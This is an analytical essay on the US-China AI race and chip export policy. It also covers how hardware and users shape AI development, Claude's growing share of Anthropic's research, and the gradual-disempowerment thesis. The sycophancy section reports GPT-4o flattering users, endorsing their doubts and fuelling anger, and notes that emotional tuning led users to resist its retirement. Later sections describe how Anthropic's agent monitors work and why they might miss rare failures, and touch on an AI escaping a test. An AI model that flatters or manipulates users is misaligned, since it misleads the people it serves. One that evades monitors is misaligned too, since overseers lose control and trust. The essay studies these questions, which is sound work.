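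China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the "AI Plus" plan of 2025, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its main aim is to get industries to use AI, to strengthen the economy and offset demographic problems. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. China's top planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

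Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, writes in a 2025 paper on race rhetoric that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost exclusively from the West, where many of the people telling it stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

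The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, gives examples of such self-interest. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". But some of the fear was sincere, or at least not meant for the public. Musk raised the Chinese threat in a private email to his co-founders in 2017.

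Ó hÉigeartaigh may also understate Chinese ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have all said that they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that they invest far less than American companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, for example, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a company may spend little because it cannot buy what it needs. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had been allocated 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, the company had the ambition to train a frontier model but could not get the chips it wanted.

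The Chinese government's intentions are harder to establish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that researchers have to infer them from public statements and successive versions of the rules, because policy debates in Beijing are closed. Public statements can mislead, as they did when the Soviet Union renounced biological weapons but secretly kept developing them. Beijing could also change its mind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up to AGI", though he soon started a fund that invests heavily in the energy and data centres an American build-out would need. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and urge the United States not to provoke it into starting.

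The evidence suggests that Chinese companies are building much the same kind of model as American ones, but that their government has not started a crash programme to build them. Some dangers don't depend on the government's aims. A Chinese model as good as Mythos at breaking into computers would be dangerous whether or not anyone in Beijing wanted superintelligence. But the fear that China will reach AGI first and dominate the world depends much more on those aims. Americans who infer them from what Chinese labs can do are reasoning as their predecessors did about the missile gap.

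Talk of a race can also help start one. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race because each expects the other to, and governments could make the same mistake.

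### What an American slowdown would do

ChinaTalk's December analysis examines what would happen to Chinese AI if American labs slowed down. It concludes that the United States could probably slow down and keep its lead, even without an agreement with China.

The argument depends on what the analysis calls drafting: Chinese labs benefit from following American ones, as a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Distillation is one form of drafting. Chinese labs can also copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American labs have paid full price, and learn from published research or stolen secrets. If drafting saves them 6 to 7 months, Chinese labs that are now 6 to 7 months behind would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. They get less of this help when American labs slow down.

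If American labs stopped improving their models altogether, Chinese labs would catch up in 6 to 7 months at their present speed. But that speed depends partly on having better American models to learn from. Once Chinese labs had learned what they could from the last one, they would have to do more of the work themselves, and on ChinaTalk's figures catching up would then take up to 13 or 14 months. A complete stop of three months would therefore leave the Americans ahead on either assumption, and one of 18 months would lose the lead on both. Whether the lead would survive a one-year stop depends on how much Chinese labs would slow down without new American models to learn from.

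Nobody in government or at the leading companies is proposing a complete stop, so ChinaTalk considers two milder policies. The first limits what labs can use, such as their computing power or the help they get from AI in research. This would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of the reduction. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power, or four doublings, gives American labs a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Giving up half their computing power would therefore cut the lead to just under 10 months. If Chinese labs still made up half of that lead through distillation, the actual gap would shrink from 6.5 months to about 5.

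The second policy lets labs keep building but makes them test new models for longer before release. If American labs held each model back six more months, Chinese labs would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. According to the analysis, the true gap, which includes unreleased models, would stay about the same or even widen. But longer testing, like other tests at release, would not slow research inside the American labs.

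ChinaTalk first considers the counterargument that Chinese labs make better use of each chip. Anson Ho of Epoch is not convinced. He argues that labs with more computing power can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect labs with less to improve their software faster. Chinese labs have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American labs can use those too.

Another is that American labs are already ending distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But Chinese labs can buy access through resellers, and hiding the reasoning does the least to protect programming skills, since customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes. In September Anthropic accused Alibaba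 of a distillation campaign that involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

If the new defences work, they will strengthen America's position but weaken ChinaTalk's argument. Chinese labs would fall further behind, giving the United States more time. But the labs would also depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them.

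The kind of slowdown also matters. During Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company could still sell its new model. Chinese labs could then start learning from it immediately, and might use it for the same research that its developer had to postpone. Delaying the release as well would prevent this.

ChinaTalk's estimates also describe only the present. A slowdown of several years would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up, and IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 might not last. In *America First*, the blog mtslive argues more narrowly that if public American models improved more slowly, labs that depend on frontier models might race to keep up but be unable to take the lead. That seems right for a slowdown of some months, but it leaves open whether Beijing would let its companies continue at full speed. *China's Mythos Moment* asks whether Chinese regulators will panic, as the White House did, when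 one of their own companies builds a similarly dangerous model.

Many of the rules that companies oppose by citing the race would hardly slow anyone down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls typical proposals from 2025 relatively cheap. They include publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can help with mass-casualty attacks. Even someone who rejects ChinaTalk's estimates could accept such rules without expecting China to overtake the United States.

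### Chip sales as a test

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022 to limit their use by Chinese AI developers and the Chinese military, but its policy has changed direction several times since 2025. If rivalry with China dictated American policy, the effect should be clearest in chip sales, because a shortage of computing power holds Chinese labs back more than anything else.

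The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and then allowed them again within months. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China, according to HotHardware's *From Ban To Fee*. That December Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which performs roughly six times as well as the H20, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. He kept the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

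Under the conditions set in January, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Chinese buyers could receive no more than half as many chips as American buyers, exports could not reduce the supply to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. By May the US government had licensed about ten Chinese companies, and Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that each could buy up to 75,000 chips.

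Officials gave several reasons for allowing the sales. Trump said that the 25 percent charge would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, then a White House adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. The last two reasons also concern rivalry, but the goal is for the rest of the world to depend on American technology, rather than to reach AGI first.

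US policy on chip sales to China was a compromise between reaching AGI first and making China depend on American technology. The wish for revenue, trade talks with Chinese president Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying from Huang all shaped it. If the government had cared only about reaching AGI first, it would have sold China no advanced chips, and it would have stopped Chinese companies from renting them in foreign data centres long before November 2026. A government concerned only with dependence would have sold the chips without a quota or a 25 percent charge. The administration told AI companies they could not pause because China wouldn't, while it was also licensing hundreds of thousands of chips that would have helped Chinese labs catch up.

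Few of those chips arrived, because Beijing's planners have to approve every purchase and Beijing kept most of the chips out. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer of 2026. Together that is about 5 percent of the 400,000 or more that they and Alibaba had approval to buy in January. Regulators wanted most of the rest kept in Hong Kong, whose data centres could not supply enough power to run them. By November about 600,000 chips were waiting there.

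China wants to depend less on American technology, and Chinese officials reportedly worry that Nvidia's H200 chips, which have to pass through the United States, contain hidden vulnerabilities. Yet when China turned the chips away, DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and gone back to Nvidia's. A government whose overriding aim was to reach AGI first would presumably have let its labs have the H200s. The refusal is better evidence of China's aims than the wording of the AI Plus plan, because it required a real sacrifice. It doesn't prove that Beijing isn't racing, since a government that expected a long contest might accept a slower start to build its own chip industry.

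The United States tightened its policy again in November, apparently prompted by a scandal rather than a Chinese advance. Huang resigned after revelations of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, who may have helped send restricted chips to China. On 16 November, days after he left, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The next day Nvidia announced, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) adds that Beijing promised unspecified countermeasures against the rule.

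### The dialogue with China

While they argued about chips, the two governments began to talk about the dangers of AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreement. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", the term Trump prefers, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

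Trump and Xi described their aims differently. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

An incident channel could help if, for example, an AI agent that had escaped from an American test broke into a Chinese hospital's computers. Without a warning, Beijing might take the break-in for a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones to pass on. As of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel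 or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could go further. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges could improve each side's tests, but neither government would learn from them how fast the other's labs were advancing, which both would need to know to keep to a common limit on speed.

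Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military action without human involvement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The promise about military decisions was probably easier to make because it doesn't require either country to build its models more slowly.

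Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the current relationship allows. He says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will have to decide whether to extend a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

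## How AI systems and tools shape the people who build them

The United States and China argue over advanced chips because a country without enough of them can't train the largest AI models. Chips also influence which ideas AI researchers try. A technology can influence its makers without having any aims, by making some choices easier than others. Users' reactions to a finished product can influence them too, and at some companies AI models now do much of the work of building the next ones.

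### Graphics chips and neural networks

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available computers and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating these adjustments, dates from 1963, and others reinvented it twice. But the field took about three decades to accept networks with many layers as promising research.

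Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns means calculating a million entries, each from 1,000 multiplications, and no entry depends on any other. The main chip in an ordinary computer is good at complicated instructions but poorly suited to this work, because it runs them largely in sequence and fetches its numbers through a narrow channel to memory. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once, because its designers wanted it to draw moving pictures for games and films. Researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to classify pictures of cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

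Nobody at the chip companies had meant to favour neural networks, and video game players paid for much of the hardware. Most AI researchers had spent decades on symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as rules. The programming languages they learned, LISP and Prolog, handled rules well but made neural networks awkward to build.

How long neural networks had to wait for suitable chips depended on what people were buying, though a determinist could say that they had to wait for their parts in any case, like Heilbroner's steam engine. If nobody had wanted realistic video games, the chips might have come much later, and if a government had paid for them in 1985, they might have come sooner. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

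Companies now design chips specifically for neural networks, which reinforces an advantage that began by accident. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop. A company can recover that money only if customers still want the same calculations years later, so it backs methods already in wide use. Capsule networks, for example, were an attempt to help programs recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. Someone with an idea like this has to prove its worth on slow machines or persuade a manufacturer to build a chip without that proof.

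*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Chips optimised for it could hold back text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too. Writing programs for chips that are not yet widely available gives manufacturers a reason to make those chips. This seems easiest for a frontier lab, which can also promise to buy them.

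The evidence that AI research has narrowed is modest. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) analysed the topics of papers posted online and found that their diversity had stagnated rather than shrunk. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than university papers but had more influence. Company researchers tended to specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods and on ethics or health. The study came out two years before ChatGPT, so it can't show the effect of the investment that followed.

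Hooker also doubted that labs could keep making progress with ever larger neural networks, and compared this to building a ladder to the moon. The models have improved greatly since then, so the approach has worked better than she expected. We still don't know what the alternatives would have achieved with the same money.

Common tools also affect the race between labs. If every lab trains similar networks on similar chips, a laggard can copy the leader fairly easily, so leads tend to be small. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, small leads make a race dangerous. Common tools also make it more likely that if one lab holds back, what another builds instead will be much the same.

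### The model that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had started flattering them. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and trains the model to give high-scoring answers more often. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

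Suppose somebody asks a model whether to leave a secure job to sell candles. In this made-up example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while on users' clicks they score 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. A company can therefore train a model to flatter without anybody wanting it to. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

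People could still have stopped the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests before release measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' response, and finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

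In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block future releases if a model behaved badly, even when users rated it well. User feedback had pushed the design towards sycophancy, and the company's managers reversed the change within days.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Four months later, when OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it tried to remove GPT-4o altogether, withdrawing it from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, explains that OpenAI wanted to get rid of a confusing menu of models. Many people had never changed the default, GPT-4o, so they had missed a year of improvements.

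Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". On 8 August Altman said that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and by 12 August all paying users could use it again. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities.

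Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it, usually for work. Users' rights came up more often in posts that complained about losing a choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, whose owners had chosen to comment in public, so the results don't show what most users wanted. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified about 57,000 posts. About 30 percent were about experiences with GPT-4o or trust in OpenAI, and about 10 percent were about users' rights and how companies should govern AI.

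ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so losing a few hundred angry ones would have made little difference to OpenAI. But some of the protesters were paying customers who could switch to a competitor, and one wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini." Competition can therefore influence how a model talks as well as how soon a company releases it. OpenAI's own explanation was that some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

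*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Training rewards answers that people like, some people become attached to the model, and they object when the company tries to replace it. This can happen even if the model has no wish to survive. After withdrawing GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it because customers missed it, even though the company had acknowledged shortly before the GPT-5 launch that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

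In January OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after restoring it, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because the company had restored the model only for paying customers. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but users got 15 days. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users made their own substitutes. They could do this because developers kept access to the model, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

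OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite users' protests, but it says their complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust how warm the model sounded. The protesters also delayed the retirement, though the company still decided when it would happen.

### How much of the research Claude does

At Anthropic, the models now write most of the software used to build later models. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts the lines that the company's records attribute to Claude. Those records have gaps, and automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines, so people may have written well under 20 percent. But lines of code are a poor guide to who is in charge, because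 an engineer can settle a design in two sentences and leave Claude to write the two thousand lines that implement it.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It polled 130 research staff in March, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks this is probably too high as well. METR (2026), a review published that May, found that a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

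Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Anthropic published a broader measure in September, one of three it proposed for tracking the pace of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the measure uses a scale Epoch devised, which runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. Claude "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close direction. It "leads" when it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and did none of it entirely by itself.

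Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, which are based on Slack messages and other internal records. The index also counts only work that crosses a threshold, which can exaggerate change. Suppose Claude did 70 percent of each of 26 tasks in February and 80 percent in August, and that it "leads" a task when it does more than 75 percent. The index would go from none of those tasks to all of them, although Claude's share of each had grown by only a seventh.

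METR's October estimate of Anthropic's progress is more recent and more direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but nobody has shown that the acceleration can sustain itself.

The work that people still do is one limit on how much AI can speed up a company. If that work originally took a tenth of the time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the whole job takes 19 percent as long, so the company works about five times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the company could work only ten times faster. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into an example, because engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

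The other obstacle is that each improvement may be harder than the last. If a new model doubles the speed of research but its successor takes three times as much research, the successor will take 50% longer to arrive. If the successor takes only one and a half times as much research, it will arrive in 25% less time, and progress will keep accelerating as long as that pattern holds. Anthropic's figures measure how much AI helps but not how much harder the next step is, so they can't show which case applies. The company writes that "recursive self-improvement is not inevitable".

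### Choosing the questions and checking the answers

People still choose most of what AI tools work on. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool, and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude mostly decided how. Even in the AI safety project where Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

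Claude's judgement about what to try next is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and asked its models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time. By April 2026 the figure for the best model was 64 percent. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

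A tool can also influence which questions researchers choose without proposing any. Claude's agents do best on problems whose results a computer can score, so a researcher with little time will be tempted to pick those. The chips Hooker describes had a similar effect by making some calculations easy to run. The same temptation could be harmful in AI safety, where some of the most important questions, such as whether a model would behave well if nobody were watching, are hard to score. Managers can counter it through how they divide the company's computing power. According to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week in July.

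Checking code is getting harder. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and spends the same time on review, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Anthropic therefore has Claude review every proposed change too. In a test on past code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. It may miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, because the two are similar.

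The company relies even more on software to monitor its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A program checked each action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks and passed about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to people.

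The people who read those 50 cases learn what the software flagged as suspicious, but not what it missed. They could look for missed problems by reading records at random. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 records has a problem they would recognise. To rule out a problem as rare as 1 in 47,000 with the same confidence, they would have to read about 141,000 records. So people can check whether the agents usually behave well, but they have to rely on other AI systems to find the rare case that might matter most.

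### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this kind of worry to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power, and without any single dramatic advance. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and so on.
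2. AI will become able to do more and more of what people contribute, at lower cost.
3. Companies and states that replace people with AI will outcompete those that don't.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people lose the influence that being needed gave them.
5. Losses in one area make it harder to resist in others. For example, people who no longer earn wages have less money to spend on politics, and a government that doesn't depend on their taxes has less reason to listen to them.

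If all five premises hold, each step can seem sensible to whoever takes it, and people may notice the overall result only when they are too weak to reverse it. The third premise is Dafoe's theory of competition applied to institutions, and it is at least plausible, because companies already replace workers when machines are cheaper. The fourth is less certain. Retired people, for instance, still have a great deal of influence in democracies because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes and property rights count only while somebody enforces them. Governments still need judges, police officers and soldiers for this, and they can refuse unjust orders.

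I think the best reply is that the argument needs people to stay passive for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. But if the loss is gradual, people will still have much of their power when the first harms appear. They could use it to tax AI, require human judges and officials, or slow development. A law that bound all competitors would remove much of the pressure in the third premise.

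This reply shows that gradual disempowerment is avoidable. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, since they describe it as a possibility and call for regulation and international coordination. The disagreement is about whether people would act in time. GPT-4o's users got a response within a day, but they were defending something they could see and were paying for. Someone whose vote matters a little less each year has no equally obvious moment to protest.

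Anthropic's staff are not in that position yet. In November executives could still postpone the next model and briefly keep new ones out of capability research. The company also still has researchers who remember how to do the work themselves. If they lost that skill, the company would find it much harder to stop using Claude, even if it had begun to distrust the model.
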